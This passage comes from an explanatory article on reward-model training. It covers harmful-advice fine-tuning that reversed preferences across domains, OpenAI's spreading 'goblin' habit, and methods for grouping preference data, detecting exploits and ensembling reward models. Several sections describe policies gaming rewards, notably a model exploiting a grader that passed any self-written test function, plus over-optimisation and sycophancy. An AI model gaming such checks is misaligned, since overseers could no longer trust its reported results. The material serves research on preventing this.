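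Puri and Prakash also trained the two underlying language models on the same data by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained them to write the harmful answers and did not use the sound ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used both, raising the harmful answer's probability relative to the sound one's, with each probability measured against the starting model's. Language models do not output a reward score, so the researchers counted a model as preferring the harmful answer when its average log-probability per token was higher for that answer.

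| Percentage of test pairs favouring the harmful answer | Llama, medical | Llama, financial | Qwen, medical | Qwen, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.2 | 56.1 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 66.8 | 71.2 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Reward model | 87.6 | 97.6 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

Llama and Qwen differed much more here than as reward models. DPO moved Llama by more than 40 points and Qwen by about 8. The one exception to the overall order was on relationship advice, where the Llama language model trained with DPO on medical pairs favoured the harmful answer 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the reward model.

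Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but the comparison is not fully direct. DPO changes an answer's probability relative to the starting model, while the test used the probability itself. If the starting model strongly favours a sound answer, DPO could make the harmful answer more likely relative to the sound one than it was before, as the loss requires, but still leave it less likely than the sound one. The test would then count no change. Reward models don't have this problem because their loss and their test use the same score.

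The language models' answers are better evidence that the harm stayed limited. On the eight open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, and none of 800 were misaligned after DPO.

### How one degree reverses a preference

Without its constant term, the reward model's score w · h can also be written as

r = |w| × |h| × cos α

where α is the angle between the weights w and the features h, taken at the answer's last token. In the Llama reward model, |w| is about 1 and |h| is about 145, and neither changed much during fine-tuning. The average features of sound answers started at 77.9° to the head, for a score of about 30. Those of harmful answers were at 92.8°, for a score of about −7. After fine-tuning on medical pairs, the averages were about 90.0° for sound answers and 89.0° for harmful ones, or scores of about 0 and 2.6. A 37-point lead had become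 a deficit of less than 3 points, and the final order depended on a difference of about one degree.

Puri and Prakash propose that the preference reverses in two stages. First, the features of sound and harmful answers move closer together, which they call compression. By step 10 of 63, the Llama model had lost about 70% of the original difference between the two answers' angles to the head, but the harmful answer still scored higher in only 8.1% of pairs after medical training and 3.3% after financial training. Then the features rotate relative to the head until the harmful answers have the smaller angle. The politeness control went through the same compression, but the sound answers' angle was still about 1.2° smaller at the end, so compression alone does not reverse the preference. Puri and Prakash leave open whether compression is necessary for a reversal.

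The head turned by less than half a degree, although it was not frozen during training. Almost all the change was in the features beneath it, so inspecting the head would not have revealed the problem. Puri and Prakash caution that a higher learning rate or longer training might have turned the head further.

Part of the compression may come from the reward-centring term in the training loss, which had a coefficient of 0.01. In its usual form, this term is the coefficient times the square of the sum of the two scores. If the polite and plain answers in a control pair both start at about 30 points, the term is 36, while the Bradley–Terry loss for two nearly equal scores is about 0.7. The first steps of training the control would then have mostly pulled scores towards zero. The DPO models, whose loss has no such term, instead increased the angle between sound and harmful answers.

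Neither stage explains why 1,000 medical pairs should affect legal advice. A likely reason is that the network uses much the same features to score soundness in every domain, so reversing their effect everywhere takes a smaller change than reversing it for medicine alone. Puri and Prakash cite earlier work on language models, which found that a narrow solution exists but that a general one reaches a lower loss for weight changes of the same size.

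The fine-tuning data also contained no legal or financial pairs with ordinary labels, which would have countered the spread. A pooled dataset would include such pairs, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of 1,000 bad pairs in a large mixture. It is closer to what happens when a developer adapts a finished reward model to one domain. Zeng and colleagues found a milder case in 2023, when training on Harmless alone pushed accuracy on Helpful well below chance.

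Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the reversed reward models. For the ideal policy with a fixed β, a deficit of 3 points has a much smaller effect than the original lead of 37. The original version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove most of that difference in effect.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not alarm the company until a larger rise with GPT-5.4 led it to investigate again.

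That investigation pointed to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, instructed the model to act as a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

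OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks from reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them. Because this figure is a share of datasets, it does not measure the size of the bonus or the chance that a particular use of either word raised a score. Answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of that playfulness from the effect of the words themselves.

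OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and never describes it as a reward model trained on preferences. The company uses more than one kind of reward. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, distinguishes preference reward models from judges that apply a rubric. A rubric that rewards playful language could favour mentions of goblins, as a trained reward model could. The incident shows how a policy spreads a rewarded habit, but it is therefore not evidence of a fault in mixed preference data.

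The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that as creature words became more common in training samples with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without it. Under the exact solution to the training objective, this would not happen, because a bonus on one prompt leaves the answers to every other prompt unchanged. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so a bonus on one can change its answers to others.

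The change in live use was less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Other training also changed between the two releases, so these figures do not contradict the measurements taken during training. They suggest that the habit spread most readily to styles similar to the rewarded one.

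Later training data could then reinforce the habit of mentioning creatures. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, and the policy produces more answers that do. Developers reuse the policy's answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from them, even where it isn't rewarded. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

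OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used more creature words than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that bans talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the words in Codex without changing the model's weights.

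### When a habit leaves its prompt

The incident prompted a laboratory study of which behaviours stay limited to the system prompt they were trained under. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then measured narrowness, which is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

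The researchers hypothesise that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default should change the default persona, so its effects should spread widely. To measure closeness, they averaged the network's internal features at the end of the input over 10,000 web texts, once with each system prompt and once with none. They then computed the angle-based distance between each prompt's average and the average with no prompt. Habits trained under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

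After Llama was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When Qwen was trained under a shortened version of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This supervised experiment did not reproduce the spread OpenAI saw from the Nerdy prompt.

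Across three persona prompts, goblin training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts to only 0.4%. When the researchers first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt, that rate was 46.4% before the same persona training and 68.0% after it. Reusing goblin-filled answers as general training data could prepare a model in the same way, in which case OpenAI's feedback loop would explain more of the spread than the original reward. The results only suggest this, because the study used small models and mostly supervised training.

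### Remedies for each kind of spread

A developer can check whether the reward model or the policy has spread a preference by having the reward model score matched answers from outside the original setting. If it scores the harmful or goblin-filled answer higher, the fault is in the reward model. If it does not, but the policy gives such answers anyway, the policy has spread the preference. Both can happen in the same system.

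When a preference spreads inside the reward model, fixing it requires changing the scores through different data or training. The obvious repair is to add correctly labelled pairs from other domains to the fine-tuning data, though Puri and Prakash did not test this. They do propose training with a penalty that preserves the original score gaps, to learn whether compression is necessary. A KL penalty on the policy would only slow the harm. Grouping similar scores could turn the reversed pairs into ties, because the average gap is well within the tolerance that Viswanathan and colleagues used for Skywork models. But the scores are so compressed that this tolerance would also make most other answers tie, and a smaller one would leave the harmful answers ahead.

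Developers also need to know what a reward model has learned. Sodhi and colleagues train a language model to write rubrics, rewarding each one by how closely a judge applying it agrees with the reward model. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the resulting rubric described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise, a fault similar to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The rubric is easy to read, but the method learns only one per domain. Mentioning a word that appears in very few answers would also do little to increase agreement, so the rubric might well omit a preference for a rare word such as "goblin".

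Once a habit has spread beyond the setting where it was trained, correcting the reward in that setting stops further reinforcement but does not undo what the policy has learned. Filtering the habit out of the training data prevents the next model from copying it. Zhao and colleagues propose a more general measure, persona-preserving regularisation, which trains the model under a chosen system prompt while adding a KL penalty on its answers without one. With this penalty, Llama mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt but 6.1% under other prompts. Mixing in the original model's answers without a system prompt during training worked about equally well.

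The method also helped in reinforcement learning on coding problems where a faulty grader gave full marks to any program that supplied its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. After ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-4B exploited the fault in 41.8% to 54.7% of answers, depending on the system prompt. With the new penalty, it did so in at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% before training to 44.2% with the new penalty and 45.4% with ordinary GRPO. A standard KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the exploit, but accuracy rose to only 40.7%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the new penalty's advantage over the standard one is uncertain.

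The penalty can only preserve good behaviour that the starting model already has. If that model's supervised training data was already full of goblins, the penalty would help to keep the goblins. It also would not have corrected a reversed reward model in the domain where the policy was training.

Preferences can also spread in useful ways. In a separate experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of other evaluations, even when the trait data came from a single domain. A penalty that preserves default behaviour might block such gains. Zhao and colleagues found that coding improvements persisted under the penalty, but they did not test traits like honesty.

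## Grouping preference data by its features

Fine-tuning on medical pairs can change a reward model's scores for legal advice because both subjects share one network. A developer could try to prevent this by sorting the preference data into groups and giving each group its own reward model, or its own head on a shared network. If nobody recorded which standard each labeller applied, the developer has to infer the groups from the data, using a clustering algorithm that puts items with similar features together. Unlike the grouping of scores in the hedging experiment, grouping the preference data changes what the reward model learns.

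### How to form the groups

K-means, a widely used clustering algorithm, needs a list of numbers for each item and a chosen number of groups, K:

1. Pick K starting centres, for example K random items.
2. Assign each item to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the items assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

No step increases the total squared distance between the items and their centres. The result can depend on the starting centres, so people usually run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the smallest total.

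To group prompts, a developer can use the features that a language model computes for each one. If g is the group of prompt x, the score becomes

r(x, y) = w_g · h(x, y) + b_g

Both answers to a prompt go through the same head, so the constant b_g cancels when their scores are compared. If the developer grouped answers instead of prompts, two answers to one prompt could go through different heads. Training each head only on pairs within its own group would then leave the offset between the heads undetermined. The same problem arises when labellers never compare refusals with helpful replies.

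K-means groups items by their largest differences, which may have nothing to do with preferences. Suppose two features describe each prompt. One is 3 for coding and −3 for chat, and the other is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. With equal numbers of all four combinations, splitting the prompts by subject puts each prompt at a squared distance of 1 from its group's centre, compared with 9 if they are split by harm. K-means with two groups therefore separates coding from chat, and each group still mixes harmful and harmless requests, whose standards conflict.

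Grouping preference pairs by how the preferred answer's features differ from the rejected one's would more closely reflect the reason for each choice. One group might contain pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and another, pairs in which the shorter one was. A head for each group could fit its pairs almost perfectly. But the grouping depends on the label of which answer was preferred, which doesn't exist for a new answer, so the developer would not know which head to apply.

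There appears to be no published experiment that clusters a reward model's internal features by task, trains one head per cluster and measures over-optimisation. The evidence comes from related methods that group annotators, split a network into experts or cluster gradients.

### When separate groups help

Separate groups remove the bias that comes from averaging different standards, but each group has less data. Suppose two equal groups of people disagree about the score gap between two answers. One group's true gap is δ points above the average and the other's is δ below it. If n comparisons are split fairly evenly between the two answers, a pooled model learns the average gap with a standard error of about 2/√n. Its mean squared error for either group is then about

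δ² + 4/n

Dividing the comparisons among K equal groups removes the δ² but raises the other term to 4K/n. Separate models are therefore more accurate when

δ² > 4(K − 1)/n

With 400 comparisons, two groups are worth separating if δ is above 0.1. At 0.1, one group would choose an answer 52.5% of the time and the other 47.5%. For eight groups, the typical deviation from the average would have to exceed 0.26. This calculation assumes that the developer has sorted everyone correctly and that nothing learned from one group helps with another.

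Data from one group often helps with another. *Visual-ERM* (2026) trained a reward model on charts, tables and SVG drawings, separately and together. The model trained only on charts did reasonably well on charts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 40.1, but scored only 17.2 on tables and 11.3 on drawings. Training on all three gave the best overall result, probably because mistakes such as misreading a layout can occur in any of them. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) found a similar benefit from combining image and video tasks. Its combined model also beat single-task models given the same number of training updates, so longer training alone does not explain the advantage.

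These tasks have largely compatible standards, so δ is small and pooling is the better choice. The Helpful and Harmless datasets are closer to the opposite case, because models trained on either one scored well below chance on the other.

Grouping by prompt adds no information to a reward model that receives the prompt as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had learned from the prompts when to apply each standard. Separate heads are more likely to help when the network is small or the developer trains only the heads. Grouping by annotator can add information, because an ordinary reward model never receives the annotator's identity.

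Separate heads also offer limited protection if training keeps changing the underlying features, as it did in Puri and Prakash's experiment on harmful advice. A second head for legal advice would have used those altered features too. To isolate the groups, a developer would have to freeze the shared network or train separate ones, and separate networks need much more data. Dividing 20,000 pairs among ten models would give each 2,000, which is about the minimum Gao and colleagues found.

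### Grouping annotators

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study people who have different reward functions but share the features on which those functions depend. The score for person i is

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(x, y)

Here ψ is a list of k features trained on everyone's comparisons, and θ_i contains the k weights of one person's head. If a language model produces 4,096 features and a shared layer reduces them to 16, each person needs 16 weights. For 100 people, the shared layer and all the heads contain 67,136 weights, compared with 409,600 if each person had a head on the original features.

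Suppose there are N people with n comparisons each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the policy trained for one person falls short of the best policy by at most about

√(S/(N × n) + k/n)

S measures the complexity of the shared features and the heads. The error from learning the features falls as more people contribute, but the error from learning a person's own weights depends on how many comparisons that person provides. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a worst-case error below roughly √(k/n). For a newcomer, the developer can freeze the features and fit only the k new weights.

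The guarantee requires people's weights to vary in all k directions. If nearly all the annotators had the same taste, their comparisons would provide little information about the features that matter to a new person with unusual tastes. The guarantee also requires the comparisons to cover the kinds of answer the target policy would give, which is hard to ensure once training moves the policy away from its starting model.

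Training a policy for each person would take a lot of resources, so Park and colleagues also propose grouping the annotators. Their objective is to find K heads and assign each person to the head that gives that person's choices the highest probability. A developer can alternate between assigning people and refitting the heads, as k-means alternates between assigning items and moving centres. Because the method groups people by their choices, two annotators can share a head even if they labelled different subjects.

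The corresponding limit on the average shortfall is roughly

(kK/n + S/(N × n) + D²)^(1/4)

D measures how much each person's preferences differ from those of their assigned group. It is the largest difference, over all the reward models being considered, between how well a model fits the person's data and how well it fits the group's. Adding groups reduces D but increases the first term. More comparisons cannot remove D, because they only make the estimate of the same disagreement more precise.

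The first term depends on n, the number of comparisons per person, so recruiting more people does not reduce it. Where this term dominates, halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons from each person, compared with four times as many for the limit on personal heads. Park and colleagues explain that the result for groups is weaker because it has to hold for every possible assignment of people. The result is an upper limit with unknown constants, so a developer cannot use it to choose between three groups and six.

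Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this approach in a small experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model, on comparisons from 21 annotators. Alongside the reward model, they learned an embedding for each annotator, a list of 16 numbers intended to represent that person's preferences. They then divided the annotators into two groups by these embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the separate models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

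All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shashidhar and colleagues report the pooled model's accuracy only overall, not for each group, so part of the difference could come from some groups' annotators being easier to predict. They also did not compare their groups with random ones. Under these conditions, a gain of about one point is weak evidence for or against grouping, since even the pooled model had learned very little.

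The embeddings don't clearly show that the annotators form groups either. In an earlier run with eight numbers per annotator, the researchers highlighted a similarity of 0.80 between two people, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 people make 210 pairs, and if their lists of eight numbers were random, about one pair would be at least that similar. When the researchers used 16 numbers instead of eight, they also singled out different annotators as similar.

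### Training experts and merging them

A mixture of experts lets the network learn its own division of labour. It replaces some layers with several parallel versions, called experts, and a small router decides which ones process each token (a word or part of a word). Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, use experts while training a reward model, then merge them back into an ordinary network:

1. Copy each feed-forward layer of a language model to make eight experts.
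2. Make one expert shared, so that it processes every token with a fixed weight α.
3. Train the network on preference pairs while the router divides the remaining weight, 1 − α, among two, four or six of the other experts for each token.
4. Measure the average weight of each expert on a small set of examples.
5. Replace the experts with one layer whose parameters are the weighted average of theirs.

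The shared expert learns from all the data, which reduces the problem of too few examples per group. Merging limits the influence of an expert that has learned a bad rule. With α at 0.5, the router could give such an expert almost half the weight on a token, but if it used the other seven experts equally on average, each would contribute only about 7% of the merged layer.

Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps without a KL penalty and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. With the ordinary reward model, built on TinyLlama-1.1B, the gold score rose early and then collapsed while the reward model's own score kept rising. With the merged model, the gold score rose for most of the run, then fell slightly near the end. It rose higher when four or six experts had been active during the reward model's training than when two had. With four or six active experts,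 merged models also reached higher gold scores than unmerged ones.

Merging had less effect on preference accuracy, as these results for TinyLlama show:

| Reward model | Harmless | Helpful | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Two active experts, unmerged | 59.8% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| Two active experts, merged | 56.4% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Six active experts, unmerged | 57.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
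| Six active experts, merged | 58.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |

The Harmless and Helpful tests contained 500 pairs each, so sampling error alone is about two points. The advantage over the ordinary model is larger than that, but the ordinary model scored 44.6% on Helpful, which is below chance, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The differences between merged and unmerged models with six active experts are too small to support firm conclusions.

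The policies' gold scores rose steadily, but their answers improved less than those scores might suggest. With GPT-4.1 nano as a separate judge, the policy trained with six active experts beat the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 36.4% of comparisons and lost in 23.3%, with the rest tied. Against the starting model, the same policy won 32.3% and lost 27.8%. The policy trained with two active experts was almost exactly even with the starting model.

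This method reduced over-optimisation, but it is not good evidence for keeping groups apart. Fu and Xue trained separate reward models for Harmless and Helpful, so the experts never had to resolve the conflict between the two. The router also chose experts token by token, and the paper does not show that any expert specialised in a task or quality. The best results came after averaging the experts, which ended their separation. Some specialisation during training may still have helped, because a shared weight of 0.5 gave a higher gold score than 0.75 or 0.9, although 0.1 also did worse than 0.5.

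### Directions and weights instead of groups

Decomposed reward models, introduced in 2025, use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of assigning each preference pair to one group. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. PCA finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a head. This method doesn't need the labels that heads with named attributes require, and a few comparisons from a user can set each head's weight.

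PCA can find a preference that an ordinary reward model averages away. Suppose half the annotators always choose the longer of two answers and the other half always choose the shorter. The preferred answer is then longer than the rejected one half the time, so a reward model that gives each answer a single score learns no preference about length. But the differences in length between preferred and rejected answers vary widely, so PCA can find length as a direction.

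PCA would find the same direction even if nobody cared about length, because the preferred answer would then be longer half the time by chance, and the differences in length between preferred and rejected answers would vary just as much. To distinguish disagreement from indifference, the developer needs several choices from the same person. PCA also doesn't give the direction a sign, so the developer has to use comparisons to determine whether a user wants more or less of the quality.

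In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) tested whether several directions work better than one in a method that trains the policy directly. DPO penalises a rejected answer as a whole, including any correct steps in it. GAW-PO computes a gradient for each token in the rejected answer and compares it with the gradient of the preferred answer and with the average gradient of all preferred answers. If a token's gradient points in a similar direction to either, it penalises that token less.

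One average may be too crude for a dataset of 209,000 pairs on many subjects. The researchers therefore compressed each preferred answer's gradient to 1,000 numbers and grouped the gradients by direction, using a version of k-means that ignores their length. They then compared each rejected token with the average gradient of every group and used the highest similarity. These are the results on 11 benchmarks, averaged over three runs:

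| Average directions | All 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | Other ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no clustering | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| Two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 | 44.96 |
| Four clusters | 47.94 | 75.63 | 45.17 |
| Eight clusters | 47.89 | 75.61 | 45.12 |

Using four clusters raised the overall average by 0.12 points, less than the uncertainty of about 0.2 points implied by the variation between runs. Using two clusters gave a lower average than using none, mostly because of a drop on HumanEval+. Scores on the other two coding benchmarks also fell by about two points each. On HumanEval+, using two clusters was hardly better than giving every rejected token the same reduced weight, which scored 62.40. Dutulescu and colleagues do not identify the cause of the HumanEval+ drop.

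The clusters did affect the training. With eight clusters, a cluster's average gradient determined the weight of 47% of rejected tokens, compared with 21% for the single average, but using the clusters more often did not make them more useful. GAW-PO trains no reward model, so this is indirect evidence about separate heads. It does show that a plausible grouping can damage one task while leaving most others unchanged.

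Developers can also train one reward model on all the pairs and weight each pair differently. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn these weights from a small target dataset that represents the intended use. They train a reward model on the weighted pairs, measure its loss on the target data and calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. They then give more weight to pairs that reduce this loss, whatever their source, and continue training.

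When the target was mathematics, science and coding, weighting the preference data reduced the loss on held-out pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so training on 155,577 general preference pairs without weighting had helped little. In a separate comparison that used the same stopping rule for every method, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best method for selecting a subset of the pairs reached 0.619.

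The learned weights also helped combine two sources of labels. Without weighting, 45,000 human-labelled pairs gave a better reward model than the same pairs mixed with 110,000 labelled by Gemini. With weighting, the mixture did better than either source alone. This suggests that the mixture contained useful pairs that were outweighed by others when all pairs counted equally.

One version uses 4,609 parameters to predict a pair's weight from a text embedding of the prompt and both answers. Similar pairs therefore receive similar weights, but the groups have no boundaries between them. Driss and colleagues learned this rule with a reward model of half a billion parameters and applied it to models of up to 7 billion, where it still reduced the loss. It also worked on pairs they had not used to learn the rule.

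The weights favour one target, however, so an assistant that needs several incompatible standards would still need several models or some way to tell the standards apart. The target data must also be trustworthy, because if its labellers have a consistent bias, the method will give more weight to other pairs with the same bias. The experiments measured how well the reward models predicted preferences and ranked language models, but did not include training a policy against the reward models.

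### How many groups, and where a prompt belongs

Developers can choose the number of groups, K, by testing several values on held-out preference pairs and comparing each group's model with the pooled model on the same pairs. Repeating the comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show whether the grouping itself helps. The total distance in k-means cannot determine K, because the best achievable total falls as K rises and reaches zero when every item has its own group.

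Training a policy against each version and scoring its answers with a separate gold model is a more relevant test than held-out accuracy, but takes more compute. Fu and Xue did this for different numbers of active experts, but kept the total at eight. Shashidhar and colleagues tested only two groups. Testing only one number of groups can mislead, because in the GAW-PO results two clusters did worse than one average, while four did about as well as the average.

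Some prompts belong to more than one group. A request for a program that calculates a child's dose of paracetamol involves both coding and medicine. K-means would assign it to one of them, and a small change in wording might send it to the other. A developer could instead combine the scores, with weights p_g that depend on the prompt's distance from each centre:

r(x, y) = sum over groups of p_g(x) × r_g(x, y)

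Averaging the heads' scores with weights makes the change between groups gradual, but it again lets one quality compensate for another. Suppose the coding head gives 4 points to an elegant program that gives the wrong dose and 2 to a clumsy program that gives the right one. The medical head gives them 0 and 1.5. With equal weights, the program with the wrong dose scores 2.0 and the one with the right dose scores 1.75. The heads' scores might also be on different scales, since each head learned only from comparisons within its own group.

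The weights should depend on the prompt, not the answer. If they depended on the answer, the policy could raise its score by writing in a style that gives more weight to a head that assigns higher scores. Fu and Xue cite a similar risk as a reason for merging the experts instead of using a router, where the policy exploits one expert's unusually high scores for certain inputs.

### Detecting and removing exploits

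Features can also reveal that a policy has started to exploit a reward model, even if the developer never divides the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared the policy's internal features for eight over-optimised and eight normal answers to each prompt, and found visibly different patterns. The over-optimised policy repeatedly produced apologies, so the difference may partly reflect shared wording, but a repeated phrase is often what a developer needs to detect.

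InfoRM, the approach behind *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), turns this idea into a measurement. It trains a reward model to compress its features, keeping information that helps to predict preferences and discarding the rest. Its cluster separation index then groups the policy's answers in the compressed space. For each group, it finds the distance from the centre to the nearest answer by the starting model and multiplies this by the number of answers in the group. The index is the sum of these products:

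index = sum over groups of (number of answers) × (distance to the nearest starting answer)

If 100 answers form one group at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a new group at a distance of 6, the index rises to 105. When the index rises sharply during training, the developer should inspect the new group. This check doesn't require a gold reward at every step.

The index measures how unusual the answers are, not how bad they are. If a policy discovered a much better way to explain mathematics, its answers could also form a distant group. Conversely, a policy could exploit the reward model by more often giving a kind of bad answer that the starting model gave occasionally. Those answers would have close neighbours in the starting sample, so the index might barely change. The sum grows with the number of answers, so developers should use the same sample size each time.

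*HARVE* (2026) changes the reward model once developers know which exploits to remove. It uses a small set of good answers and matching answers that contain a known exploit, such as misleading formatting. From the differences in their internal features, it finds several directions associated with the exploits and removes the part of the head that lies along them. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted features, the new head is

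w′ = w − V(Vᵀw)

Moving an answer's features along any of these directions no longer changes its score. The method needs no further training and leaves the network beneath the head unchanged. *HARVE* also provides evidence that exploits lie along several directions, so the policy could still use the others if only one were removed. Its edits affected other patterns of presentation as well as length.

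The edit can remove useful information too. Suppose a head gives a weight of 3 to correctness and 1 to hedging. If the unwanted direction is purely hedging, the new weights are 3 and 0. But if the direction estimated from the example answers is 0.6 for correctness and 0.8 for hedging, the new weights are 1.44 and −1.08. The reward model then gives correctness less than half its original weight and penalises hedging, even when caution is appropriate. Examples that differ only in the exploit reduce this risk, but they cannot identify an exploit that nobody has noticed.

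## Several heads trained on the same labels

A developer can look for unnoticed errors by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preference pairs and comparing their scores. If the models give an unusual answer very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong about it. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the computing resources this method needs by replacing three full reward models with three heads on one network. Earlier experiments with separate models had already shown that an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

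### Ensembles of separate models

The first results were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random head and trained each on a different random half of the comparisons. They hoped to reduce labelling by asking people only about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. With 4,096 comparisons, this worked no better than choosing pairs at random. In a test with synthetic labels whose true probabilities were known, the rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

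Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used ensembles to train policies instead. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold reward model of 7 billion and, in the main experiments, proxies of only 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies, which differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores, illustrated here with three scores for each of two invented answers:

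| Rule | Answer A, scored 4, 3 and 1 | Answer B, scored 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.89 | 2.40 |

The average favours A, whose high score depends on one enthusiastic proxy. The other two rules favour B, on which the proxies agree.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to 75% when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the labels. With the reversed labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. A percentage change in a reward score depends on where the score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. Measured by win rate with a quarter of the labels reversed, the gain was modest and hardly depended on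 the rule. The ensembles' answers beat those of single proxies 57.8% of the time with the average, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance penalty.

PPO optimised the proxies more strongly. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. When the policy trained on the average score with noisy labels, the variance among the proxies' scores grew about 2.5 times, compared with 20% under the variance penalty. The policy was therefore moving towards answers on which the proxies disagreed, as expected if it was exploiting errors that only some of them made.

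These errors came from small proxies and randomly reversed labels. Random reversals favour no particular style, so the experiment did not include the consistent biases that human labellers can introduce.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open language model from Google, at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

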